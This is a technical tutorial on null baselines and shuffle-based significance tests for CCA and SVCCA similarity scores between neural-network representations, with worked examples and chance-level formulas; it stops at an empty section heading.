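# Null baselines and significance tests for subspace similarity between neural networks

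## What is being compared, and what a null baseline is

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers at each layer. Researchers who study these internal representations often want to know whether two separately trained networks represent something in the same way, and they usually answer with a similarity score between 0 and 1. For example, *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 features associated with emotion words in one small language model with 24 in another and got a score of 0.83.

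A reader can't tell from that number alone whether the similarity is high. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), the method that produced it, finds the best-aligned directions in two tables of numbers, and almost any two tables have some directions that align fairly well. The reader also needs a null baseline, which is an estimate of what the same procedure returns when there is no relationship to find. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) calls a similarity score "uninterpretable without a baseline".

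### Representation matrices and concept subspaces

A representation matrix is a table with one row per item, usually an input, and one column per coordinate of a network's internal space. For example, if we feed n sentences to a network and record the activations (the output values of the units) at a layer with 512 units, we get a table with n rows and 512 columns. If we feed the same sentences to a second network in the same order, row 7 of both tables comes from the same sentence. Rows that correspond in this way are called paired rows, and n is the number of pairs. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), defines representational similarity as a score computed from two such tables with the same inputs.

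Claims about emotions or calendar terms concern only part of a layer's internal space. A concept subspace is the span of a small set of directions associated with one concept, meaning every point reachable by adding up multiples of those directions. One way to find a concept subspace is to use class means. For months, a researcher averages the activations over sentences that mention January, does the same for each other month, subtracts the mean of the twelve averages from each, and takes the span of the resulting differences. This span has at most eleven dimensions because the twelve differences add up to zero. Another way is principal component analysis, which needs no classes. It finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, so a researcher can run it on activations from inputs about the concept and keep the top few directions. However, the inputs may vary most in something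 unrelated to the concept, such as sentence length.

The emotion result depends on a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite another network's activations as a combination of many learned directions, called features. Only a few features are active on any given piece of text, which tends to make each one easier to interpret than a single unit of the original network. Each feature has a decoder vector, the direction the SAE adds in the model's internal space when that feature is active. Lan and colleagues collected the features for a concept by listing keywords (such as "joy", "grief" and "rage") and looking for features with such words among their five most strongly activating tokens (words or pieces of words). The decoder vectors of those features span the concept subspace.

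### Why the comparison runs through the rows

We can't compare two networks by measuring the angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other. Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, the two models behind the 0.83, have internal spaces of 512 and 768 dimensions, so the angle between a vector in one and a vector in the other is undefined. Equal widths would not solve the problem, because two networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights spread their information over their units differently. Coordinate 12 in one network therefore has no counterpart in the other. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) point out this lack of neuron-to-neuron alignment in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*.

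Raw coordinates are also unreliable because multiplying all activations at a layer by an invertible matrix A, and the next layer's weights by the inverse of A, leaves the network's output unchanged. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, in *SVCCA*, therefore wanted a measure that ignores any such change, and CCA has this property. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, think this ignores too much. Scale matters in training. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, makes progress first along the directions in which the data vary most, and networks trained from different starting points tend to share their large principal components. A measure that ignores scale gives the same score to two networks that agree only in those large components and to two that agree only in tiny ones. The objection seems right, though limited, and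 it explains why people rarely use plain CCA.

The rows of the two tables are paired, and each column is a vector of n numbers, one per row. The columns of both tables are therefore vectors in the same n-dimensional space, however wide the networks are, so angles between them are meaningful. Raghu and colleagues define a neuron as the vector of its responses over a dataset, and a layer as the subspace that its neurons span.

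Two kinds of subspace are involved, and they are easy to confuse. The concept subspace lies in a network's internal space, while CCA compares column spaces, which lie in the n-dimensional space of the rows. When the rows are inputs, projecting each of the n inputs onto the k directions of the concept subspace gives a table with n rows and k columns, and CCA compares the column spaces of two such tables. A high score then means that inputs' positions along one network's concept subspace are close to linear functions of their positions along the other's.

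Lan and colleagues instead use SAE features as rows, with each row holding one feature's decoder vector. Their emotion comparison has n = 24, and a high score means that the 24 directions are arranged similarly in the two models, up to a linear transformation. Unlike sentences, features have no natural partners, so the researchers ran the same text through both models and paired each feature with the one in the other model whose activations correlated with it most strongly. The pairing is therefore itself an estimate made from data. Adding rows is also harder, because a researcher can feed in more sentences, but the two SAEs and the keyword list determine the number of emotion features.

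In both designs, the score depends on how the rows of the two tables are paired, so reordering the rows of only one table destroys the correspondence. The order of the columns doesn't affect the score.

### Canonical correlation, step by step

Harold Hotelling introduced CCA in a 1936 paper. Given tables X and Y with paired rows, CCA chooses a weighted sum of the columns of X and a weighted sum of the columns of Y that have the highest possible correlation, called the first canonical correlation. It then chooses more pairs of sums in the same way, requiring each new sum to be uncorrelated with the earlier sums from the same table, until there are as many pairs as the narrower table has dimensions.

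A small example can be done by hand. Take four paired rows and two columns per network.

| Row | X, column 1 | X, column 2 | Y, column 1 | Y, column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

We first centre each column by subtracting its mean. The columns of X become (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1), and those of Y become (6, −1, −3, −2) and (−1, 6, −2, −3). The cosine of the angle between two centred vectors equals their ordinary correlation, which is why CCA can be done geometrically.

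The next step is to find an orthonormal basis for each column space, which is a set of perpendicular vectors of length one with the same span as the columns. This usually requires a standard matrix decomposition, but here the columns within each table are already perpendicular, so we only need to divide each column by its length, which is 2 for both columns of X and √50 ≈ 7.07 for both columns of Y. We call the resulting matrices Q_X and Q_Y.

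Now multiply the transpose of Q_X by Q_Y. Each entry of the product is the cosine between one basis vector from X and one from Y:

| | Y, basis vector 1 | Y, basis vector 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X, basis vector 1 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| X, basis vector 2 | 0.424 | −0.424 |

No single column of X correlates with a single column of Y at more than 0.71. The canonical correlations are the singular values of this product, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors along its main perpendicular directions. The two rows of the product are perpendicular, so its singular values are their lengths, √(0.707² + 0.707²) = 1 and √(0.424² + 0.424²) = 0.6.

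One can check them directly. Add the two centred columns of Y and the result is (5, 5, −5, −5), exactly five times the first column of X. Subtract the second column of Y from the first and the result is (7, −7, −1, 1), which correlates at 0.6 with the second column of X. CCA has found a perfect match that no column-by-column comparison would turn up. (With only four rows it was bound to find one. After centring, everything lives in three dimensions, and two planes through the origin of a three-dimensional space always share a line.)

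The singular values are also the cosines of the principal angles between the two column spaces. The smallest principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The next is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to the pair already used, and so on. In the example, the angles are 0 and about 53 degrees. Morcos and colleagues instead rescale the covariance between the two tables by the inverse square roots of the covariances within them, which gives the same singular values.

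### From many correlations to one score

Published comparisons mostly report one number, and three summaries are in use. The largest canonical correlation, 1 in the example, shows whether the networks share at least one direction. Raghu and colleagues use the mean, 0.8 here, and people who report a CCA similarity usually do too. Kornblith and colleagues report both the mean and the mean of the squares, which is 0.68 here and gives less weight to weak correlations. A baseline computed for one of these summaries can't be used for another.

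A mean also hides how the individual correlations vary. Ten canonical correlations of 0.83 have the same mean as eight of 1 and two of 0.15. The code released with Google's *(SV)CCA for Representational Insights in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) returns the individual correlations and their directions, so there is little reason not to examine them.

A weakness of plain CCA is that a direction carrying almost no variance counts as much as one carrying most of it. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) addresses this by applying a singular value decomposition to each centred table and keeping only the main directions of variance. It then runs CCA on what remains and averages the correlations. The number of directions kept is the retained dimension, k. Raghu and colleagues generally kept enough directions to explain 99% of the variance, but k can also be fixed in advance. They justified discarding the other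 directions on the grounds that networks seem to need few of their dimensions. In a network trained to classify small photographs, they restricted a layer of 512 units to the top 25 directions that SVCCA had found, and accuracy barely changed. However, the analyst has to choose how many directions to keep, and a different k can give a different score from the same data. SVCCA also gives the same answer after an invertible linear change of coordinates only if the change preserves the retained subspace.

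Projection-weighted CCA takes a weighted mean of all the canonical correlations. Morcos and colleagues proposed it after comparing layers during training with the same layers at the end and finding that many canonical correlations kept changing well after the network's performance had settled. They also tracked the 100 directions that were most stable by mid-training and the 100 that were least stable. The most stable directions remained so, while the least stable soon lost their correlation with the rest of training. They concluded that the unstable directions were probably noise, and that an unweighted mean that includes them typically understates how similar two networks are.

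Their weights reflect roughly how much of X runs along each canonical direction. For the i-th canonical correlation, let h_i be the corresponding weighted sum of X's columns, scaled to length one. The i-th weight is the sum of the absolute inner products of h_i with the original columns of X, divided by the total of these sums over all i. The score is the weighted average of the canonical correlations. In the worked example the two weights are equal, so the score is 0.8, the same as the mean. Multiplying the second column of X by three leaves the canonical correlations unchanged, but the weights become 0.25 and 0.75 and the score falls to 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.7. If the weights come from Y instead, the score is still 0.8. The measure is not symmetric, so anyone reporting it should state which network supplied the weights.

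### Null hypotheses, p-values and effect sizes

A null hypothesis is a precise statement that the relationship being tested is absent. For two representation matrices X and Y, Gröger and colleagues use the null hypothesis that the matrices have no relationship beyond their marginal statistics, which are the properties each matrix has on its own, such as its width and the spread of its columns. Other null hypotheses are possible, and the choice between them matters more than the statistics computed afterwards.

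The null distribution is the set of scores that the whole procedure gives when the null hypothesis is true. If the original analysis cut both tables to k directions and averaged the correlations, every null score has to come from the same steps. The null distribution is centred above zero because canonical correlations cannot be negative, so chance correlations don't cancel out in the average as positive and negative ordinary correlations do.

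The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a score at least as high as the observed one. With K simulated null scores, Gröger and colleagues estimate it as

p = (1 + number of null scores at or above the observed score) / (K + 1).

The added ones count the observed score as a member of the set, so p is never exactly zero. If 4 of 999 null scores reach the observed value, p is 5/1000, or 0.005. If none does, p is 0.001, the lowest value possible without more simulations. A p-value measures how surprising the score would be if the networks were unrelated, so a p-value of 0.001 does not mean there is one chance in a thousand that they are unrelated.

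A p-value does not measure how similar the networks are, so a careful comparison also reports an effect size. For example, suppose each network is represented by a single column, with 10,000 paired rows, and the two columns have a correlation of 0.05. Chance correlations at that sample size have a standard deviation of about 0.01, so the observed correlation is five standard deviations from zero and p is below one in a million. Yet the columns share only 0.25% of their variance. The effect size for a similarity score also has to be read against the null baseline. It can be either the observed score minus the average null score or a calibrated score, which is rescaled so that zero is a high quantile of the null distribution and one is perfect similarity.

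### Three questions a baseline can answer

Which null hypothesis to use depends on what the researcher wants to claim. A statement such as "these two models represent emotions similarly" combines at least three claims.

To test whether the paired rows correspond at all, the right baseline keeps both tables and shuffles only the pairing. If the 24 emotion features score no better in their proper order than in random order, the 0.83 is an artefact of the method. If they do score better, something links the rows of one model to the rows of the other, though that link could still be very general.

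Two language models trained on similar text probably have a lot in common throughout, so the chosen subspace may not correspond more closely than others would. To test whether it does, we need scores from other subspaces of the same dimension, or from random groups of 24 features, taken from the same two models.

To test whether the similarity is specific to emotion, a baseline needs groups of features that match the emotion group in other respects but have no connection with emotion. Randomly chosen features are not matched closely enough, because emotion features also respond to particular common words, and the researchers may have found unusually good partners for them in the other model. Lan and colleagues suggest, as future work, drawing the same number of well-correlated feature pairs without regard to meaning. If those also scored around 0.83, the models would still be similar, but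 the similarity would not be specific to emotion.

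## Why unrelated subspaces can score high

In the four-row example above, the mean squared canonical correlation was 0.68. That looks like strong agreement, but two planes chosen at random in the same space would average 0.67. Unrelated subspaces score high whenever they are large compared with the number of rows, and we can calculate the size of the effect.

### The average squared correlation is q/N

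Suppose X and Y have n paired rows. After centring, each column sums to zero, so the columns lie in a space of N = n − 1 dimensions. (*Spurious Information in Large Markets* (Rice, 2026) also replaces n with n − 1 when the means come from the data.) Let U and V be the column spaces of the centred X and Y, with dimensions p and q, where p ≤ q.

The derivation uses the projection matrices P_U and P_V, which take any vector to the nearest vector in U and V, respectively. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues. The trace of a projection is the dimension of the subspace it projects onto, so P_U has trace p and P_V has trace q.

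Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2024), in *Canonical Correlation Analysis*, a review of the mathematics, prove that the squared canonical correlations are eigenvalues of the product P_U P_V. The other eigenvalues are zero, so

trace(P_U P_V) = the sum of the p squared canonical correlations.

(Some statistical packages report this sum under the name Pillai's trace, as Kornblith and colleagues point out.)

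Now suppose the two subspaces have nothing to do with each other, so that V is equally likely to point any way in the N-dimensional space. The average of P_V over all these orientations can't favour any direction, so it must be a multiple of the identity matrix. Its trace is still q, so the multiple is q/N. Putting this average into the product gives

average of trace(P_U P_V) = (q/N) × trace(P_U) = pq/N.

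There are p correlations, so the average squared correlation is q/N. In the four-row example, q is 2 and N is 3, so the average is 0.67.

The smaller dimension p has dropped out. If one network's subspace has 5 dimensions and the other's has 50, the chance level is the same as for two subspaces of 50 dimensions. (The formula also gives the average overlap of two random subspaces inside one network, with the layer's width in place of N, though real subspaces may overlap more because they share coordinates.)

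The derivation assumes only that V has a random orientation, so the activations can have any distribution. It also works for shuffled rows. The average of P_V over every reordering of Y's rows has trace q and doesn't change when the rows are reordered. The only such matrix on the centred space is again q/N times the identity, so for any two tables, the mean squared canonical correlation over all shuffles is exactly q/(n − 1).

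Individual chance scores also stay close to this average. For two random 20-dimensional subspaces with N = 100, the mean squared correlation is 0.20, with a standard deviation of only about 0.011. A value of 0.25 would therefore be very unlikely by chance, even though it is only slightly above the baseline. Anyone who assumed a baseline of zero would badly misjudge both values.

### Why the best-aligned pair scores much higher

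Individual correlations vary a lot around the average, because CCA looks for the best-aligned pair of directions first. Suppose we fix one direction in U and search V for the direction that correlates with it most strongly. The squared correlation is the share of the fixed direction's squared length that lies in V, which is q/N on average, so searching one side alone gives a correlation of about √(q/N). CCA also searches U, which raises the maximum further. When both subspaces have k dimensions and k is much smaller than N, searching both sides roughly doubles the correlation, to 2√(k/N).

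For example, if two tables are unrelated, with k = 20 and N = 1,000, the chance correlation between two single columns is typically about 0.03. The best match in V for one fixed direction in U has a correlation of about 0.14, and the best match between any direction in U and any direction in V has a correlation of about 0.28.

The exact result is a law that Wachter published in 1980. It describes the whole set of squared canonical correlations between two independent tables when p, q and N are all large. Bykhovskaya and Gorin give its density and its two edges, which are the values between which nearly all the squared correlations fall. Writing a for p/N and b for q/N, with a + b below one, the edges are

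(√(a(1 − b)) ± √(b(1 − a)))².

Bykhovskaya and Gorin illustrate this with a simulation of two tables of random Gaussian numbers, each with 500 rows, one with 100 columns and the other with 150. (They don't centre the columns, so N is 500.) The true correlations are all zero, yet the edges put the sample canonical correlations between about 0.12 and 0.86, and the simulated histogram follows Wachter's density closely. They warn practitioners that clearly nonzero canonical correlations in high dimensions do not imply that two data sets depend on each other.

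Comparisons of neural networks often retain the same number of directions in both, so that p = q = k. Write c for k/N. The lower edge is then zero and the upper edge is

λ = 4c(1 − c).

The largest canonical correlation between two unrelated subspaces is close to 2√(c(1 − c)), where c is the retained dimension divided by the number of rows. This value reaches 1 when the retained dimension is half the number of rows.

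Published scores are usually means of the unsquared correlations, so we also need the average of √x under Wachter's law, where x is a squared correlation. For p = q = k the density is

f(x) = √(x(λ − x)) / (2πc · x(1 − x)), for x between 0 and λ.

Multiplying by √x and simplifying leaves the integral of √(λ − x)/(1 − x) from 0 to λ, divided by 2πc. Substituting u = √(λ − x) turns it into the integral of u²/(u² + 1 − λ) from 0 to √λ, divided by πc, which is a standard integral. Let t be the angle with cos t = 1 − 2c. Then √λ = sin t and √(1 − λ) = cos t, and the answer is

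mean canonical correlation = (sin t − t cos t) / (πc), for c up to one half.

As a check, at c = 1/2 the angle t is a right angle and the mean is 2/π, or 0.64. Its square, 0.41, is below the mean squared correlation of 0.5, as it must be. When k is no more than about a tenth of N, the chance mean is about 0.85√(k/N) and the largest chance correlation is about 2√(k/N), so halving either one takes four times as many rows.

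Wachter's law assumes that k is large, so it shouldn't be used for k = 1. There is then only one correlation, and the score is its absolute value. The correlation between two unrelated columns is roughly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. The average absolute value of such a variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so the expected score is about √(2/(πn)). That's 0.08 for 100 rows and 0.16 for 24.

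### Chance scores for typical comparisons

The table applies these formulas to two unrelated subspaces of k dimensions each. The last column uses a correction from *Multivariate analysis and Jacobi ensembles* (Johnstone, 2008), which describes how the largest squared correlation varies around the upper edge when the dimensions are finite.

| Retained dimension k | N = n − 1 | Mean squared correlation | Mean correlation | Largest, Wachter's edge | Largest, median from Johnstone's formula |
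|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 23 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 23 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The largest correlation between two unrelated 20-dimensional subspaces is about 0.80 by chance with 101 rows, but below 0.3 with 1,001 rows. A score of 0.80 is therefore convincing evidence that two networks share at least one direction with 1,001 rows, but not with 101, so readers need both the subspace dimension k and the number of rows n to interpret it.

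The typical largest correlation is a little below Wachter's edge, and the gap grows as k shrinks. The edge isn't a hard limit, though. For k = 20 and N = 100, the edge is 0.80, but Johnstone's formula implies that about one comparison in twenty would have a largest correlation above 0.81. Johnstone finds in simulations that his approximation is reasonable in the upper tail for dimensions as small as 5. He also warns that traditional software has often tested the largest correlation with an approximation based on the F distribution, which he calls "astonishingly inaccurate" beyond two or three dimensions. A researcher who takes a p-value from a statistics package should check how the package calculates it.

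Rows with N = 23 correspond to 24 paired items, the number in the emotion comparison by Lan and colleagues. If the analyst keeps ten directions on each side (k = 10), unrelated subspaces would have a mean correlation of about 0.59, well below the 0.83 that Lan and colleagues report. But the chance level rises quickly with k and reaches 0.83 at about k = 18. (The calculation for k above N/2 needs an adjustment, described below.) Judging the result therefore requires knowing k as well as the score and the number of features.

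High chance correlations also hide real ones. Suppose two networks share one direction, with true correlation r, and are otherwise unrelated. Rice, drawing on earlier mathematical work, reports that for p = q = k the shared direction separates from the chance correlations only when r² is greater than c/(1 − c). For k = 20 and N = 100, r has to exceed 0.5, and for k = 10 and 24 paired features, about 0.88. Below that threshold, the shared direction's sample correlation is no larger than the biggest chance ones, so the analyst cannot identify it from the list of correlations.

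This also matters for negative results. A comparison with 24 rows that fails to beat its baseline provides very little evidence about whether the networks are related, because it could have detected only a nearly perfect shared direction.

### When the data cannot produce anything but a match

In the most extreme case, chance doesn't enter into it. Two subspaces whose dimensions add up to more than the dimension of the space containing them must intersect. If p + q is greater than N, the column spaces of X and Y share at least p + q − N dimensions, and each shared dimension contributes a canonical correlation of exactly 1. (In the four-row example, 2 + 2 − 3 = 1.)

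A researcher could easily want to know whether two networks arrange the months in the same way. Suppose we average each network's activations for each month, as in the class-means method above, and use the twelve averages as the rows of a table. One network's table has 512 columns and the other's has 768.

Centring leaves N = 11 dimensions. Unless the twelve vectors happen to lie in a smaller space, the 512 columns of the first table span all eleven, and so do the 768 columns of the second. The two column spaces are then identical, so all eleven canonical correlations equal 1, as does their mean. The score would still be 1 if we swapped January and August in only one network or replaced one table with random numbers. Shuffling doesn't help, because every shuffled score is also 1, which makes the p-value 1.

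The problem comes from the choice of rows, and the months themselves have little to do with it. Suppose that we instead use the month vectors only to define an eleven-dimensional concept subspace in each network, and then project the activations from 5,001 sentences onto those subspaces. The two tables now have eleven columns each and N is 5,000. The chance mean is about 0.04, so a high score would mean something. (It might still not mean anything about months in particular.)

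When p = q = k and k is more than half of N, 2k − N of the correlations must equal 1. The remaining N − k behave like the correlations between two random subspaces of N − k dimensions each, so the formula for the mean still applies to them, with (N − k)/N in place of c. For k = 18 and N = 23, thirteen correlations are exactly 1 and the other five average about 0.41. The overall mean is 0.83, the figure given for the emotion comparison.

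Kornblith and colleagues proved that the problem affects every similarity measure that gives the same answer after any invertible linear change of coordinates in one of the networks, not only CCA. Suppose two tables X and Y have the same shape, with n linearly independent rows and at least n columns. We can add rows to each until it becomes an invertible square matrix. Multiplying the inverse of the enlarged X by the enlarged Y gives an invertible matrix A, and XA = Y. So Y is X in different coordinates, and a measure unaffected by such changes must give X and Y the same similarity to any third table Z.

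Once the width reaches the number of rows, n (or n − 1 if the columns are centred), the measure cannot distinguish between such tables, whatever the networks have learned. This holds for any measure with this invariance. Kornblith and colleagues add that some convolutional networks, which process images, have layers with more units than training examples. They say it would be odd if comparing two networks required more examples than training them did.

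They proposed giving up the invariance. Measures that ignore only rotations, reflections and overall scale keep the distances between items, which still differ between networks when the width exceeds n. This removes the guaranteed match but doesn't bring the chance score down to zero. Gröger and colleagues find positive chance levels across many kinds of measure.

### What truncation in SVCCA repairs

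SVCCA instead avoids the guaranteed match by first reducing each table to k columns. If 2k is less than N, no correlation has to be 1. The reduction also removes the directions in which small disturbances in the data can greatly change the canonical correlations.

A chance level remains after truncation, but k replaces the width in the chance mean for two unrelated networks. The main directions of variance are no less prone to chance alignment than random ones. CCA ignores how much variance each kept direction carries, and if the networks are unrelated, there's no reason for the main directions of one to point towards those of the other.

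Truncation helps even less when the sample is small. Suppose a 99% variance threshold on the twelve month vectors keeps nine directions in each network. Then 9 + 9 − 11 = 7 of the nine correlations must equal 1. The other two average about 0.36 for Gaussian data, so the chance score is 0.86, and almost any pair of networks would score high even after the recommended truncation. Keeping only two directions per network lowers the chance mean to about 0.36.

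Kornblith and colleagues also tested whether SVCCA can be used to identify matching layers. They trained ten networks with the same ten-layer architecture on small photographs, starting from different random weights. For each layer in one network, they found the most similar layer in another and checked whether it was at the same depth. Guessing would give a correct match about 10% of the time. Using SVCCA with the 99% threshold, they matched layers correctly 9.9% of the time with the mean score and 15.1% with the mean squared score. Accuracy was 1.4% with the mean correlation from plain CCA and 99.3% with centered kernel alignment (CKA), the measure they proposed.

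The 1.4% is worse than guessing, so something must have been pulling the plain CCA scores towards the wrong layers. A chance level that rises with layer width could do that, but so could other differences between layers. None of the SVCCA thresholds tested revealed the layer structure. However, all of the measures did better than guessing in Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, where the compared layers all had equal width.

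Keeping enough directions to reach a fixed share of variance, such as 99%, creates a further difficulty because the number of directions, k, then depends on how evenly a layer spreads its variance. One direction may be enough if a single coordinate has far more variance than the others, while a layer that spreads its variance evenly may need hundreds.

In a hypothetical comparison with 201 sentences (N = 200), two small networks each need 15 directions to reach 99%, and two large networks each need 60. If all four networks are unrelated, the chance mean is about 0.23 for the small pair and about 0.48 for the large pair. A plot of raw scores against size would make the large networks look twice as similar to each other as the small ones, though none are related. Comparing a small network with a large one gives a chance mean of just over 0.5, because the average squared correlation depends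 on the larger dimension.

Some current work lets the number of retained dimensions vary in this way. In *Looking Inside LLMs*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) use a version of SVCCA to measure how similar every pair of attention heads is. Attention heads are the components of a language model that move information between positions in the text. They then connect the most similar pairs in a graph. Their description of SVCCA gives 99% as an example of the threshold and lets the number of retained directions differ between the two tables.

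They also sum the correlations instead of taking their mean, after a transformation that gives more weight to those close to 1. Summing makes the score more sensitive to the retained dimension k. When k is small compared with N, each chance correlation grows like √k and there are k of them, so the chance total grows like k√k. Doubling k nearly triples it. Two heads could therefore be connected in the graph just because their activations spread over many directions. A shuffled baseline for each pair would show whether this affects the result, which depends on how much k varies between heads.

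The simplest precaution is to fix k in advance at the same value for every network. If the number of rows is also the same, all the scores in a study then have the same chance level. The drawback is that the retained directions may explain 99% of the variance in one network and 70% in another, so the comparison covers less of the second network. Fixing k still seems better when the aim is to rank pairs of networks, since the variance explained is easy to report next to each score.

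### Where the Gaussian assumption matters

Real activations are not Gaussian, but some of the results don't need that assumption. The guaranteed matches follow from counting dimensions, and the mean squared correlation over all shuffles is q/N whether or not the activations are Gaussian.

The exact distribution of the canonical correlations does depend on the Gaussian assumption. Bykhovskaya and Gorin derive it for independent Gaussian rows, where it has a simple form and depends only on p, q and N. Correlations between columns within each table do not affect it, because CCA ignores changes of coordinates. This matters in practice because the units of a neural network usually correlate strongly with each other.

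Wachter's law is more robust. In *High-Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2023), Bykhovskaya and Gorin state it for tables of independent entries that need not be Gaussian, as long as the entries have bounded moments slightly above the fourth, which roughly means that extremely large values must be rare enough. A column dominated by a handful of huge activations may not meet that condition. Johnstone proves his result on the largest correlation for Gaussian data. Later mathematicians have relaxed that assumption, but the largest correlation is still the summary that a few extreme rows are most likely to distort.

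Rice offers some evidence from daily stock returns, which are far from Gaussian. He estimated how much the returns of eight carbon-intensive industries reveal about those of four financial industries, using a measure of shared information calculated from the canonical correlations. When he shifted one set of returns in time so that the days no longer matched, the measure averaged 0.0653, almost exactly the 0.0660 that the formula predicts for unrelated Gaussian data. The formula was slightly off in the tail, where the corrected test rejected in 6.1% of the time windows instead of 5%. This is a single application with only twelve columns in total, but the pattern is what we would expect from the theory.

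Independence between rows matters more than the shape of the distribution. Bykhovskaya and Gorin say that the large-sample test of independence remains valid for non-Gaussian data, but that the assumption of independent rows can be relaxed only slightly. Language-model experiments often violate this assumption, because researchers take many sentences from the same document or many tokens from the same sentence.

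For example, suppose a researcher collects 1,000 sentences by taking 20 from each of 50 documents, and keeps 20 directions in each network. If the sentences were independent, the chance mean would be 0.12. Now suppose the activations depend only on the document, so all 20 sentences from a document give the same row. The table still has 1,000 rows, but only 50 are distinct, so N is effectively 49 and the chance mean is 0.57. Real sentences fall between these extremes, and none of the formulas can determine where.

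## Testing the pairing by shuffling it

A researcher can also measure the chance level directly by randomly reordering the rows of one table and recomputing the score. Repeating this many times gives a shuffled-pairing null, which is the set of scores these activations produce when their rows are paired at random. The method doesn't require Gaussian data or a large k, but it does require the rows to be interchangeable. Sentences from the same document usually aren't, so researchers need to choose the shuffle carefully.

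### The procedure

1. Fix every choice that affects the score: the rows, the layers, the concept subspaces, the retained dimension k and the summary (such as the mean canonical correlation).
2. Compute the score for the real pairing.
3. Draw a random order, with every order equally likely, and rearrange the rows of Y accordingly. Leave X alone.
4. Compute the score again, repeating every step that used both tables.
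5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are K shuffled scores, with K chosen in advance.
6. Report p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the observed score) / (K + 1).

Step 4 takes less computation than it might seem. The main directions of variance in Y don't depend on the order of its rows, so SVCCA's truncation gives the same k directions after every shuffle. The analyst can compute the orthonormal bases Q_X and Q_Y once, then, for each shuffle, reorder the rows of Q_Y and find the singular values of a k-by-k matrix.

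Any step that used both tables has to be repeated for every shuffle. If the analyst tried k = 5, 10 and 20 and reported the highest score, they also have to take the highest of the three scores for each shuffle. The same applies to choosing the best layer pair or matching features by their activations, which later sections cover.

The four-row example from earlier has only 24 possible orders, so we can try them all. One canonical correlation is always 1, and the other is 0, 0.6 or 0.8, in eight orders each. The mean correlation is therefore 0.5, 0.8 or 0.9. The real pairing gives 0.8. Including the original, 16 of the 24 orders give at least 0.8, so p is 0.67 and the result is ordinary for those two tables.

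### Why the test is valid for any score

The null hypothesis is that the rows of X and Y do not correspond. Formally, the pair (X, πY) has the same joint distribution as (X, Y) for every reordering π of Y's rows. This exchangeability condition holds, for example, if the two tables are independent and the rows of Y are independent draws from one distribution.

This proof that the test works follows *Exact testing with random permutations* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2017). Let s(X, Y) be any score, and let π₁, …, π_K be the random reorderings. Let σ be one more random reordering, used only in the proof.

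- If the null hypothesis is true, replacing Y with σY changes nothing about the distribution of the results. The observed score and the K shuffled scores then become s(X, σY), s(X, π₁σY), …, s(X, π_KσY).
- Any reordering followed by a uniformly random one is itself uniformly random. So σ, π₁σ, …, π_Kσ are K + 1 independent draws from the same set of reorderings.
- The observed score is therefore no more likely than any of the others to be the highest, or among the m highest. The chance that it is among the m highest is at most m/(K + 1), and ties can only lower this.

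A p-value of m/(K + 1) or less requires the observed score to be among the m highest, so p falls at or below 0.05 at most 5% of the time when the null hypothesis is true. This holds for any similarity score s, including mean canonical correlation and its projection-weighted version. Gröger and colleagues checked this by running the test with 200 shuffles on unrelated synthetic tables of many sizes, and the false positive rate stayed at or below 5%.

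The second step does require the allowed reorderings to form a group, meaning that doing one after another, or undoing one, always gives an allowed reordering. The set of all reorderings is a group, but some sensible-looking subsets aren't. For example, an analyst might accept only shuffles that move every row, to make sure the pairing is broken. But two such shuffles in succession can put a row back where it started, so the proof no longer applies. Hemerik and Goeman warn that using a set that isn't a group can produce far too many false positives, or far too few.

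### Why p is never zero

Many analysts calculate the p-value as b/K, where b is the number of shuffled scores that reach the observed one and K is the number of shuffles. Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that this gives a faulty test, even though b/K is an unbiased estimate of the probability of a score that high.

Under the null hypothesis, the observed score is equally likely to take any rank, so b is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to K. The probability that b is zero is therefore 1/(K + 1). With 1,000 shuffles, an unrelated comparison will beat every shuffle once in 1,001 tries on average, so the correct p-value in that case is 1/1,001, or about 0.001, rather than zero. In a paper that used 1,000 shuffles, "p = 0.00" is better read as "p = 0.001".

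For a single test at the 5% level, this hardly matters if K is large. The faulty rule has a false positive rate of 5.1% with 1,000 shuffles, but 9.5% with only 20, almost double the intended rate.

The problem is much worse with many tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will get a p-value of exactly zero, and these will remain significant after any correction for multiple testing, because any multiple of zero is zero.

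The number of possible orders also limits how small p can be. Twenty-four features have about 6 × 10²³ orders, so this limit has no practical effect. The seven days of the week have 5,040. The four seasons have only 24, so a test that pairs one row per season can't give a p-value below 0.04. With so few orders, it makes sense to compute the score for all of them.

Using a random sample of shuffles also adds some error to p. If p over all possible orders is 0.05, an estimate from 1,000 shuffles will typically be off by about 0.007. A sample of 1,000 is enough when p is 0.001 or 0.4, but 10,000 would be better when p is close to the significance threshold.

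### What a shuffle keeps and what it breaks

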